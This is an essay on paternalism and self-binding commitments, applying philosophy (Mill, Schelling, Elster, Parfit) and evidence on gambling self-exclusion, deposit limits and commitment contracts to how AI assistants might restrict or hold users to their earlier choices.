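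Removing the profit motive would not guarantee good judgement. In *Escaping Paternalism*, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3057* (2020), Rizzo and Whitman predict that policymakers who don't know people's true preferences will fall back on rules of thumb and unjustified assumptions, even when no pressure group is manipulating them. Product teams face the same temptation. They are likely to use a rule such as "after midnight", which is easy to program, in place of "when this person would regret it", which is hard to program.

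Republican philosophers, who trace their idea of liberty to the Roman republic, raise an objection that applies even to a wise and generous provider. They hold that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, whether or not that person ever does. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this view, calls this domination. The standard example is a slave with a kind master, who may never give a cruel order but could give one at any time. On this view, a provider that can lock any user out whenever it thinks best dominates its users, even if everyone it has locked out was later grateful.

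John Locke made a related point about governments, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion. He thought a person was worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under that of 100,000 separate individuals. A meddling friend affects one person and can't change how other people's friends behave, but a company that can change the rules for millions of assistants overnight is more like the commander than the separate individuals.

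Users, unlike slaves, can leave, but this answers the objection well only where leaving is easy. It is hard to leave an assistant that holds years of messages and manages the user's payments. Users also gain a good deal from handing over some control, and they couldn't use an assistant that had no power to act for them. Republicans can accept this, since they object to power that its subjects can't check. Users have a check on the provider's power if they can see each intervention and its reason, challenge it, and switch off the whole arrangement. A promise to use the power only for their benefit isn't enough, because it depends on the provider's kindness.

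### The suggestion at 2 a.m.

A chatbot needs little justification for suggesting a break at 2 a.m. It may be wrong about the user's considered preference, because the user may work nights or have decided that the conversation is worth a tired morning. But the mistake wastes a few seconds, and an adult who wants to continue can do so. Mill would allow the suggestion even if it irritated the user. The provider's mixed motives also matter less here, since it has little opportunity to exploit anyone by plainly stating the time. Whether such prompts change behaviour is a separate, empirical question.

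The more persistently a system intervenes, the more justification it needs. A suggestion repeated every five minutes becomes nagging, and the user's first "no" was already evidence of what they want. Ending the conversation goes further because it replaces the user's judgement with the provider's. The provider lacks the knowledge and the authority to do that to an adult who is merely up late.

The answer is different if the user keeps talking because they are afraid of what they might do when they stop. Their choices may be much less voluntary than usual, and the danger is grave, so the chatbot may press harder and repeat itself. But it should press them to contact someone who can help. When they later think about it calmly, they are unlikely to wish it had told them to go to bed instead.

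### The purchase held for ten minutes

The ten-minute hold is harder to defend, since it makes people wait whether or not they have made a mistake. The best defence is Feinberg's allowance for temporary intervention. Excitement and time pressure make a choice less voluntary, and both may fade within minutes. If the user still wants the item after the hold, the agent should treat the choice as voluntary and buy the item without further argument. A hold that starts again, or that ends only when the user gives a good enough reason, is an attempt to change the choice rather than to check whether it is voluntary.

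A shopping agent also has less freedom to interfere than a friend would, because it acts on the user's instructions and spends the user's money. Mill argued that people acting for someone else should not be free to do as they like on the pretext that the other person's affairs are their own. An agent that delays an order for ten minutes on its own initiative is not doing its job during that time. To justify the delay, it should have evidence about this particular user, such as several late-night orders that the user returned and said they regretted. It should also explain the delay the first time it imposes one, and buy at once if the item may sell out or the price may rise.

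With those conditions and a button to skip the wait, the hold seems acceptable even for users who never asked for it. Impulsive users will often press the button, and some will want a hold they can't skip. The agent can offer them one, but it would then be relying on their prior agreement rather than on its own guess about what they would want.

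## Can a user agree in advance to be stopped?

A user who asks a shopping agent to impose a hold on purchases that they can't skip has given it permission to ignore later requests to skip it. Permission can make acceptable what would otherwise be wrong, such as entering someone's home. If users can give permission in advance, the agent no longer has to guess which of their conflicting wishes should prevail.

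Most accounts of consent set five conditions. For a user who sets up a block on gambling sites, they come to this:

- The user has the capacity to decide, meaning that they can understand the block and weigh it up.
- The user has the relevant information, such as which sites the block covers, how long it lasts and how to end it.
- The user agrees voluntarily, and not because of threats or deception.
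- The agreement has a definite scope. Someone who accepts a six-month block on betting sites has not accepted one on their bank's website.
- On most views, the user can withdraw.

Self-binding is puzzling because people can normally withdraw their consent. A volunteer in a drug trial can leave halfway through without giving a reason, and it would be seriously wrong for a researcher to hold her to an earlier promise. But a gambling block matters only when its user wants to bet, and by then they no longer consent to it. The block is useless if they can withdraw at that moment, but refusing to let them means stopping an unwilling adult because of a wish they no longer have.

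### Ahab, Ulysses and the divided self

The economist Thomas Schelling approaches the puzzle in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) by describing a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab knows exactly what is happening and begs them to stop. They ignore him, and hardly anyone watching thinks they are wrong.

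Schelling suggests that people often behave as if two selves took turns in command. For example, someone who expects to want to watch a film tonight, but wishes they wouldn't, asks for a hotel room without a television and might even pay extra for it. This differs from an ordinary change of mood because they are trying to defeat their own later preference. People ordinarily plan to satisfy the preferences they expect to have, for instance by booking a room with a television.

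Schelling distrusts how easily bystanders, himself included, tend to take sides between a person's conflicting wishes. If a friend hands over his car keys before a party and demands them back at midnight, we keep them because we will have to face the sober friend tomorrow. Schelling sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but he isn't the one in pain, and he is already up when he writes about getting out of bed. He also imagines a patient who begs every night to die and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. The patient may be in agony at night and forget it by day, or may feel a gloom at night that always lifts at dawn. Schelling thinks both selves may be authentic. If they are, looking for the real one is a mistake, and we have to decide how to treat both fairly.

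The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of agreeing in advance to be stopped in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. Elster considers this imperfect rationality. A perfectly rational man could listen and sail on without being tied, but Ulysses knows he is too weak to do that, so he has himself tied up to get the same result.

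Schelling reports that Elster also proposed a way of choosing between the selves. Typically only one of them plans. The self that wants to stop betting thinks about the other and arranges things to thwart it, while the self that wants to bet thinks only about tonight's match. Elster takes this difference as a basis for identifying the planner as the authentic self. This seems sensible for many gamblers, but it is doubtful that skill at planning should give one self authority over the other. A person with anorexia may plan ingeniously against their own hunger, and few of us would side with the planner. In some gamblers, the self that wants to bet also plans, for instance by opening an account in a relative's name before the gambler sets up a block in their own.

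### The patient who signs while well

Psychiatrists face this question in practice with people who have bipolar disorder, who may know from experience that they will refuse treatment during their next manic episode and do themselves great damage. Some want to sign an instruction, while they are well, to admit and treat them anyway. This is called a Ulysses contract or self-binding directive. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that people who sign a directive cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

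The case for honouring the earlier decision begins with Schelling's point that freedom includes being able to give up options, since nobody would lend money to a person who couldn't bind themselves to repay it. Yet American law, as he described it, enforces only promises made to other people. Someone can't contract with a weight-loss clinic to keep them there until they are thinner, because the clinic must let them leave as soon as they ask. Refusing people this power out of respect for their later wishes overrides the wishes they have now. Moreover, a patient who wrote "I will say I am fine, and you must not believe me" has already considered their later objection and answered it.

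Many patients find this persuasive. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people with the diagnosis in a British survey. Of these, 82 per cent endorsed the directives and 12 per cent rejected them. Nearly nine in ten supporters gave distorted thinking during illness as a reason. Among the 65 opponents, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was valid. Only about 6 per cent of the people contacted completed the survey. The question also began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", wording much like that which Sugden criticised in Sunstein's survey. And people presumably answered when they were fairly well, so the survey mostly recorded the views they hold when they would be planning, not when they would be stopped.

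One objection to enforcing such an agreement is that the person being held may have learned something since making it. Schelling asks whether people who agree to a painful procedure may change their minds on discovering how painful it is, which they couldn't have known when they agreed. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) apply this objection to patients who sometimes ask emergency units to detain them because they fear their own suicidal impulses. These patients are generally competent to decide when they ask, and probably still competent when they later object. Lundahl and colleagues conclude that staff may use compulsion only if the patient lacks competence at the time and the care will do good, whatever the patient signed beforehand.

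They also doubt that the care helps. Clinical guidelines advise against hospital stays of more than a few days for this condition, partly because taking over people's decisions can weaken their ability to cope with the next crisis. They object to the suggestion that patients in crisis are slaves to their brain chemistry, because if brain processes abolish free will, they abolish everyone's, and the argument would justify detaining healthy people too.

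Supporters can answer that competence is often uncertain, especially early in a manic episode, when treatment would help most. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that binding oneself can seem the most rational way to deal with this uncertainty. A directive that describes how this patient behaves when their judgement starts to fail gives doctors evidence they would otherwise lack. That seems right, so a signed directive can tip the decision in a doubtful case, but it doesn't entitle anyone to lock up a patient who is plainly competent and has changed their mind.

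A gambling block needs much less justification than a locked ward because the bookmaker only declines bets, leaving the customer free to do almost anything else. Since so little liberty is at stake, it can be reasonable to hold customers to their earlier decision to be blocked, at least for a while, even if they are competent when they change their minds.

### Is tomorrow's gambler the same person?

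Derek Parfit raised a more radical doubt about authority over a later self. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, which comes in degrees and usually weakens over the years. He imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the peasants the large estates he will one day inherit. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, the nobleman signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. When he does ask, years later, she may well feel that the middle-aged man can't release her from a promise she made to the young one.

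But if the middle-aged man is almost someone else, it is unclear what gave the young man the right to dispose of the older man's property. A lifetime gambling ban that someone takes out at 22 raises the same worry when they are 60. By then, the ban may be more like one person making rules for another than like self-control.

The doubt also counts against the momentary choice. Suppose a gambler bets money tonight that he needs for next month's rent. If he and his later self are partly different people, the bet harms somebody other than the person who places it. Parfit thought great imprudence could be morally wrong for this reason, which strengthens the case for preventing it. His view therefore doesn't favour the later self in general. It has hardly any force against an overnight delay, since a person is very closely connected to who they were the day before, but much more against a commitment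 that lasts for decades without a chance to reconsider.

### Substitutes for consent

Companies that restrict their users can often point to something that resembles advance agreement, such as a clause in the terms of service allowing them to "limit access where this supports your wellbeing". This isn't informed agreement to a specific restriction, because few users will have read the clause, and those who did couldn't have told whether it meant a reminder at midnight or a week without their account.

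A company that turns on a midnight lockout by default can't assume that users who leave it on have agreed to it, because they may not have paid attention to the setting. The default may still be a decent nudge if people can turn it off in seconds, but only a user's actual choice could justify making the lockout hard to leave.

Hypothetical consent is the claim that users would have agreed if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Doctors reasonably rely on what an unconscious patient would want, because they can't ask. An assistant that talks to its user every day can ask instead of guessing.

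A user's approval afterwards, even when sincere, is a poor substitute for agreement in advance. Schelling at first thought it decisive that he, in Ahab's place, would thank the sailors. He then imagined the grateful patient learning that the other leg is infected too and needs the same treatment. The patient might now want to take back the thanks, in case somebody mistakes them for a request. The person giving thanks has the benefit and no longer has the pain. An intervention can also create the approval. If an assistant imposes nightly breaks and congratulates its user on each one, the user may come to like the breaks because of the praise. Users give better evidence of agreement when they are free of a block, know what it was like, and choose to set it again.

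Even deliberate consent can be hasty or ill-informed. The Australian Communications and Media Authority's *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025) covers BetStop, the national register on which Australians can ban themselves from all licensed online and telephone betting. Some users had signed up in distress after a heavy loss without taking in the details, and several wrongly expected the ban to stop every gambling advertisement. Slowing registration would lose people whose readiness to act soon passes. A sensible compromise would start a short block at once and extend it to a long one only if the user confirms on a calmer day.

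### Easy to tighten, slow to loosen

The most useful design for a self-imposed limit applies stricter settings immediately and looser ones only after a wait. Suppose a bet costs the user 10 the day after it is placed, and present bias halves the weight the user gives to anything in the future. A user who would gain 8 from betting compares 8 now with a felt loss of 5, and bets. If the user can raise the limit only from tomorrow, the gain is also in the future, so the user compares 4 with 5 and doesn't ask. A user who would gain 14 compares 7 with 5, asks, and bets a day later. With the delay, users ask only if they would gain more than 10, which is also when the bet is worthwhile, so nobody else has to judge their reasons.

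The result depends on the bet still being available a day later. If the match starts in an hour, the user who would gain 14 misses a bet worth making. A delay also works less well against a craving that returns every evening, because a request made yesterday can take effect during tonight's craving.

British gamblers can agree in advance to be stopped by setting deposit limits. Under the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*, gambling companies must lower a limit as soon as a customer asks, barring technical failures. They may raise a limit only if the customer asks, waits at least 24 hours, and then confirms the request. Without the confirmation, a customer who asked in one bad moment would have a higher limit available in the next. If a customer's limits conflict, the strictest applies, so someone who sets £10 a day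 and £100 a week can pay in at most £70 a week.

The rules also affect the quality of consent. Setting a limit is the default, and customers have to take a step to decline, but they type the figure into an empty box, so the company doesn't choose it. Since 30 September 2026, companies have been allowed to call a limit a "deposit limit" only if it caps the gross amount paid in, according to the Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026). A net limit lets customers pay in more after withdrawing money, so a £100 net limit and a £100 gross limit could allow very different amounts of play.

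There is less evidence that limits work than the detailed rules might lead one to expect. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, found no clear evidence in earlier research that such tools stop gamblers from spending more than they planned. A limit set far above a customer's usual spending barely restricts them.

### Expiry dates, exits and key-holders

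Self-exclusion is a lockout that the gambler requests. Gamstop, the British scheme for online gambling, and BetStop give different answers to the question of how it should end:

| | Gamstop | BetStop |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six months, one year, five years, or five years with automatic renewal | Three months to a lifetime |
| Leaving early | Not possible | After three months, with a formal declaration and a seven-day wait |
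| When the period ends | The block stays for seven more years unless the user phones to end it | The block ends by itself |
| Notice of the end | None | A message beforehand |

Gamstop will not lift a block early, according to its page *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?* This gives full weight to the user's earlier decision, but the periods on offer limit how long that decision binds them. Gamstop's *Can I self exclude for more than five years?* explains that people who choose automatic renewal can turn it off only in the last six months of each five-year period. They can't cancel the renewal in a weak moment in the second year, but they regularly get a chance to reconsider, and Parfit's doubt is a reason to give them one.

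The seven further years are harder to reconcile with consent. Someone who asks for six months and then does nothing stays blocked for seven and a half years, and Gamstop's *How will I know when my exclusion period has expired?* says nobody will tell them when the six months end. The arrangement is defensible because a free phone call ends it, provided users know this when they sign up. Sending no notice also avoids a danger that BetStop's reminders create. One former BetStop user told the Australian researchers that he had forgotten about the ban until a message said it was about to end. He waited for the day and went straight back to betting.

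According to BetStop's *Frequently Asked Questions*, users who want to end their ban early have to declare that they have discussed the decision with a counsellor or a doctor. The professional can't veto it, and the ban ends seven days later unless the user withdraws the application. In the survey by the Australian Communications and Media Authority, 14 per cent of users had tried to leave early and 2 per cent had succeeded. Several were glad that leaving was difficult, and one said that they would already have left if it had been easy.

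Eccles (2025), in *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop*, recommends considering stronger proof that the conversation took place, because several harm-reduction advocates thought that leaving was too easy. He also wants to close a gap that lets people who have been on the register before cancel a new ban at any time, without the three-month minimum. But he rejects a proposal, mainly from the betting industry, to offer only permanent bans. About 38 per cent of registrants choose a lifetime ban and 18 per cent choose three months, and some of those who want a short break might not sign up if a permanent ban were the only option.

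Neither scheme needs much of an emergency exit, because few emergencies require someone to place a bet. Locks on phones, cars or bank cards need one more, because people may have to use these things in an emergency. Schelling mentions people who had their driving licences revoked at their own request and then urgently need to drive. He also considers a smoker who has arranged to pay a forfeit for every relapse, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Economists have since tested similar arrangements, called commitment contracts. An emergency exit should allow only what the emergency requires. For example, a locked phone could allow calls and maps but keep the casino app blocked.

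A third party can also control whether a user gets out of the agreement early, or at least be told when the user tries. BetStop lets users name up to five support people, who are notified when the user applies to leave early. Eccles reports that people with a support person are more likely to choose a lifetime ban (70 per cent, against 56 per cent of those without one) and less likely to cancel. This may be because somebody is watching, or because people who can tell a friend about their gambling were already more determined to stop. Only about one in ten active users has named anyone. Among those who knew about the option and didn't use it, 45 per cent regarded gambling as a private matter and 30 per cent were too embarrassed to ask.

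### Does self-exclusion reduce gambling?

The Australian survey's results are encouraging. Among users who had previously bet on sports or racing online or by phone, 81 per cent had stopped completely and 15 per cent had cut down. Over three-quarters of all respondents said their quality of life had improved. However, only 3 per cent of the people invited took part, and 340 of the 381 respondents were still on the register. They were also unusual in that 24 per cent had named a support person. Of the two dozen or so former users who answered the question, 58 per cent had gone back to online or telephone betting.

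Studies from elsewhere show how often people get round their own bans. *A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden* found that 61 per cent of self-excluded respondents reported gambling at follow-up, possibly on unlicensed sites that the national register doesn't cover. *Self-exclusion from gambling*, a critical review, cites a study in which only 13 per cent of people under lifetime bans had not gambled at all over about six years.

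These figures are less damning than they look, because they count anyone who gambled at all as a failure. One Australian user, who had found online gambling "almost too easy" before the ban, now places a bet in the pub every couple of weeks. He may have benefited a good deal without abstaining. A better test compares how much excluded and non-excluded people gamble. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, a Swiss study with a control group, found that excluded gamblers played less often, for less time and with less money, and still reported these reductions 12 months later. However, people tend to exclude themselves when things are at their worst, so some would have cut down anyway. A control group accounts for this only if its members were equally desperate.

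Self-exclusion probably helps many people who choose it, mostly by making gambling less convenient. It is a substantial obstacle, but people can get around it. A block run by a single AI assistant would be easier to get around, since its user can open a browser or ask a different assistant.

### Three requests to lift a gambling block

Suppose a user asked an assistant in March to block gambling sites on their phone and laptop. One evening in June, the user tells it to lift the block and gives no reason. Complying at once would make the block pointless, since this is the situation it was for, but refusing indefinitely would go beyond what the user agreed to. The assistant should follow whatever rule the user chose in March for lifting the block. If they didn't choose one, it's fair to assume that someone who sets up a block would want a wait of about a day. The assistant should say when the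 wait will end, ask again then, and lift the block if the user still wants it gone. It shouldn't demand a justification, because an adult can withdraw consent without one and a person with a craving can easily come up with one.

In another version, the user has a new and good reason. They have found £600 in an old betting account and want to withdraw it, or they have taken a job testing payment pages for a bookmaker. They didn't have these situations in mind when they set the block in March, and would probably have made an exception for them. Asking what someone would have agreed to is legitimate here because it helps interpret an agreement they actually made. A gambler could invent either story, though, and the assistant may not be able to check. For the withdrawal, it can open that page while keeping deposits blocked, which gives an honest user everything they asked for and leaves little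 to gain by lying. The testing job can usually wait a day, since few people start work at eleven at night. A tip for tonight's race is also new information, but the user set up the block to resist reasons like that.

The third user says they never wanted the block and set it up because their partner insisted. Schelling found this the most troubling objection to enforceable vows. Once people can prove they have bound themselves, others will demand that they do so, and he lists employers, judges and spouses among those who might. His example is a Los Angeles judge who offered probation instead of six months in jail to a mother convicted of welfare fraud, on condition that she had herself sterilised.

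Pressure from a partner doesn't always void consent. A partner who says "I can't go on living with these debts" is giving a reason, and someone who sets up a block to save their relationship may fully mean it. But if the partner threatened violence, or took the phone and set up the block, the user never validly agreed, and the assistant has no earlier decision to honour. BetStop prevents some of this by not letting people register anyone else, but it can't detect whether someone is being forced to register themselves.

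An assistant can't easily tell whether a user was forced to sign up, and users who badly want to bet have a motive to blame their partners. Keeping the block for another day makes a coerced user miss a day's betting, whereas lifting it at once may lead a user who wasn't coerced to lose the rent. A short delay is therefore reasonable, but after that the assistant should remove the block without argument, even if the original agreement ran for years. It should also keep the request private. BetStop tells support people when a user tries to leave or removes them from the list, which gives most users some useful encouragement to stay but could endanger a user whose support person forced them to sign up.

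## What commitment contracts show

A commitment contract leaves people free to break their plan but charges them if they do, whereas a gambling block puts betting out of reach for a while. For example, someone who wants to exercise three times a week might agree to lose $10 for every week they exercise less often. Economists have tested such contracts in randomised experiments since the early 2000s, and the results are some of the best evidence on whether people who ask to be held to a plan end up better off.

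### The goal, the stake and the referee

The websites stickK and Beeminder offer commitment contracts. A stickK user describes a goal, sets a timetable and decides how much money to risk. StickK's *FAQ* describes risking money as "raising the price of failure". The user then either names a referee, such as a friend or a boss, to confirm each report, or reports alone, an option stickK calls "On Your Honor".

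Under stickK's *Terms and Conditions of Commitment Contract* (2024), a user with a weekly goal fails if the user or the referee reports a failure, or if the user sends no report within 72 hours of the week's end. The referee's report overrides the user's, and stickK doesn't check who is using the referee's account. Someone who kept to the goal but couldn't report it because they lost their internet connection still has to pay.

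Beeminder goals must be numbers that can be plotted on a graph. A user picks a rate, such as ten miles of running a week, and Beeminder draws it as a red line. Users enter their figures or connect an app that reports them. According to Beeminder's *FAQ*, anyone who ends the day on the wrong side of the line pays the pledge, and the goal restarts with a larger sum at stake.

| | stickK | Beeminder |
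|---|---|---|
| Stake | Any sum, if all stakes together come to less than a tenth of the user's yearly income | $5 to $2,430, rising after each failure up to a cap |
| Who verifies | A referee, or the user alone | The user, or a connected app or device |
| Who gets the money | stickK, or an organisation the user opposes, with stickK keeping half | Beeminder, though subscribers to its dearest plan can send half to charity |
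| Leaving early | Only with a doctor's signed form | At any time, after a week |

Beeminder's one-week delay works like the 24-hour wait that British gamblers face before raising a deposit limit. Users can change the plan, but not in time to get out of tonight's run. Beeminder chose a week partly because of a study of online grocery shoppers, who ordered more ice cream and fewer vegetables for delivery the next day than for delivery the next week. It admits that the choice was otherwise guesswork. stickK is much stricter. A user who takes on a second job or has to look after a sick parent must still meet the original goal or keep paying.

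### Who profits when the user fails

Beeminder's *Can I specify a beneficiary for my derailments?* states that collecting forfeits is the company's business model. By June 2024, stickK no longer let users with new contracts send forfeits to a charity or a friend, and it had dropped a $5 fee for setting up a contract with money at stake. Since stickK charges the user's card only after a failure, a user who always succeeds now pays it nothing.

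A provider in this position can earn more from a less effective contract. Suppose a stake of $10 a week gets a user to the gym in 60 weeks out of 100, and a stake of $100 a week gets them there in 98. The provider earns an average of $4 a week from the small stake and $2 from the large one. The user would exercise more and lose less with the large stake, but a provider that adjusted its suggestions to raise revenue would recommend the small one.

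Beeminder's pledges rise from $5 to $10, $30, $90 and so on, to quickly reach a sum the user can't bear to lose. A user who first takes the pledge seriously at $90 has already lost half that amount, $45, on earlier pledges. If pledges doubled from $5, a user who responded only at $80 would already have lost $75. The steeper schedule is fairer to people who reach a sum that works for them, but it doesn't help someone who caps the pledge at $30 and keeps losing that amount.

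Beeminder replies that users who pay seem always to have already received at least that much value from the service, and it invites counterexamples. But people who feel they wasted their money are more likely to leave than to write in. Still, a company whose customers never succeed will soon lose them, and Beeminder asks users who miss a target whether the failure was genuine, so that nobody pays on a technicality. It also has a reasonable case against sending forfeits to a cause instead. Money sent to a cause the user hates does some harm in the world, and losing money to a cause the user likes hardly hurts.

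An AI assistant could propose the goal, use the user's bank and location records to check whether they met it, and collect the forfeit if they didn't. The user would no longer need an honest friend to do the checking, but would also lose the only outsider who might notice that the stakes were too low to work.

### Early successes in saving and smoking

Two trials in the Philippines did much to popularise commitment contracts. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had picked. The account had no other advantage, yet 202 people (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group.

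In the second trial, reported in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account to deposit their own money in for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent accepted. Among everyone offered the account, whether or not they accepted, the pass rate was 3 percentage points higher than in the control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, it raised the chance of passing by about 27 percentage points for those who accepted (3 divided by 0.11).

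*A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* cites the smoking trial as an example of people seeking to restrict their own choices. Karlan later co-founded stickK.

Both trials compared everyone who received an offer with everyone who didn't, so the results can't be due to more determined people signing up. Weaker comparisons often produce more impressive results. *Open question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a similar app, calls commitment contracts "surprisingly effective" because a stickK study found that contracts with money at stake were 60 percentage points more likely to succeed. But users chose whether to stake money, and those who did may have been more determined or picked easier goals. Users whose reports nobody checks also have a reason to lie when failure costs them $50.

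The evidence on exercise is more mixed. *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change in adults*, a systematic review, found six trials that compared a commitment device with minimal contact, three of which reported on physical activity. Two of these found no increase in the first four to six months. The third found improvements in both self-reported exercise and measured fitness.

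Even a clear rise in the average doesn't show that a contract is good for the people who sign it. Smokers who signed, failed the test and lost their deposits would probably have been better off without the offer.

### Members who signed up to exercise less

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people's choosing a contract and then changing their behaviour shows that the contract helped them. Each of 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went at least 8 times in the next four weeks. They also chose between unconditional and conditional payments for 12 visits and for 16. Attaching a condition to the money can't make anyone richer, so economists usually take choosing the conditional payment as a sign that a person knows they need a push.

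Sixty-four per cent of members accepted the condition when it was set at 8 visits, 49 per cent at 12 and 32 per cent at 16. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit condition made 3.51 more visits on average than they would have without it.

Carrera and colleagues then offered the same people $80 if they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Depending on the threshold, 27 to 34 per cent accepted. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, and nobody who is trying to control their own behaviour has a use for both. The members hadn't confused the two offers or stopped paying attention. Members who expected to go well above the threshold were almost as likely to accept, so those who accepted weren't mainly people who would find it easy to go less.

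Carrera and colleagues favour the explanation that people make a good deal of random error when they value unfamiliar offers, and that some people tend to accept whatever they are offered. Those people will take both kinds of contract, which matches the data. Earlier researchers had rarely looked for such problems. Of 33 studies of who takes up commitment contracts, only 17 even mentioned explanations such as confusion or a wish to please the experimenter.

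In a second test, some members, picked at random, saw a report of their past visits and learned that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made contracts less popular, presumably because members who now expected to miss the target could see that they would lose the $80. One might expect the opposite if people sign contracts because they know their own weakness.

Many members did want to exercise more than they expected to. Carrera and colleagues measured this by asking what members would pay for a bonus on each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should pay $8 to have the bonus raised by $1, and anyone who offers more must also value the extra push to exercise. On average, members valued each additional visit that a bonus would prompt at $1.78. But this value was only weakly related to whether a member signed a contract, so the contracts were a poor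 way of finding the people who wanted help.

On average, the people who signed a contract were worse off. Carrera and colleagues estimate the loss per person at $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16, judged by what members wanted in the long run rather than how they felt on the day. They give two reasons in an earlier version of the paper. Many people missed the target and lost the money. Others put off going for the first few weeks and then went too often at the end, when each visit took more effort than it was worth.

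These losses are estimates from a model of how members trade effort against health, and Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that contracts for other goals could turn out better. FORRT's *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an entry in a register of replications, records a 2024 check that confirmed all the main results. That makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but the check did not test the results at a second gym.

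### Knowing a third of one's own weakness

Carrera and colleagues estimate that the gym members gave later costs and benefits an average weight, β, of 0.55 but behaved as though they believed it was 0.84. They knew they would be tempted to stay at home but foresaw only about a third of that temptation, since (1 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.36. The information about past visits raised this share from 0.30 to 0.49.

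The members valued the later benefits of a visit at about $9.66, so when planning calmly they would want to go whenever the effort was equivalent to less than that. They expected to go whenever it was below 0.84 × $9.66 = $8.11, but when the moment came they went only if it was below 0.55 × $9.66 = $5.31. On a day when the effort was equivalent to $7, for example, they expected to go but didn't.

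The same misjudgement leads people to choose penalties that are too small. Suppose going on a particular day takes effort worth $9, and a member can set a penalty for staying at home. The penalty is due a month later, so present bias makes the member give it less weight too. A member goes if β × (9.66 + penalty) is more than 9. The table shows three members who all have a real β of 0.55 but have different beliefs about it.

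| Believed β | Penalty the member sets | What the member does | Result, judged calmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no awareness) | None, expecting to go anyway | Stays at home | $0 |
| 0.84 (partial awareness) | $2, expecting it to be enough | Stays at home and pays | −$2 |
| 0.55 (full awareness) | $7 | Goes | +$0.66 |

The partly aware member does worst. Someone with full awareness wouldn't sign at all if no bearable penalty were enough.

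In *When Commitment Fails*, John studied low-income bank clients in the Philippines. A randomly chosen group was offered an account that required regular instalments, and those who accepted chose their own savings plan and the penalty for falling behind. The offer greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55 per cent of the clients who opened an account defaulted and lost money. A bank that looked only at total deposits would have judged the product a success.

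John suggests that many clients chose penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems. Consistent with this, clients who showed more awareness of their present bias were less likely to open the account and less likely to default, and they chose higher penalties. This probably does not explain every default, because some people with low and irregular incomes will miss an instalment however well they understand their present bias. Whatever caused the defaults, letting clients set their own terms did not protect them from harmful ones.

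*Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* reports five experiments in which people were more willing to pick the harshest contracts, with forfeits to a hated cause, for someone else than for themselves. They believed such contracts would work better on other people. People seem to see the need for a strong commitment more clearly in others, so an adviser might choose a more effective stake than the user would. But designers also choose for others, and if they do the same, they will tend to impose harsher terms than they would accept themselves.

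### What a sign-up is worth as evidence

The length a contract suggests also affects what people commit to. *Cancer, obesity, and legitimation of suggested lifestyles* describes an experiment in which 619 Americans saw an exercise contract with a suggested length of 8, 12 or 16 weeks. Those who saw a longer suggestion tended to choose a longer contract, without reducing the exercise they promised each week or the money they staked. The suggestion therefore led them to commit to more exercise overall and to more weeks in which they could lose money. A suggestion made in conversation, by an assistant the user trusts, could well have a stronger effect than one on a screen.

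Signing up for a commitment contract becomes a better indicator of self-control problems as people gain experience with the contracts. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which the workers who chose commitment contracts were at first no more prone to self-control problems than the others. A link between self-control problems and choosing a contract appeared only after workers had tried the contracts repeatedly. That supports giving more weight to a renewed commitment than to a first one.

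Low demand is weak evidence too. Few people openly pay for restrictions on themselves, even though the theory of present bias implies that many should want them. Laibson argues in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) that people obtain restrictions indirectly, by joining organisations that limit their freedom. Workers, students and customers accept the rules as part of the package, and the organisations rarely present them as help with self-control. An assistant with built-in pauses could help people in the same way, though hardly any would have asked for the pauses. But users would not have agreed to any specific restriction, so the provider would still have to justify each one.

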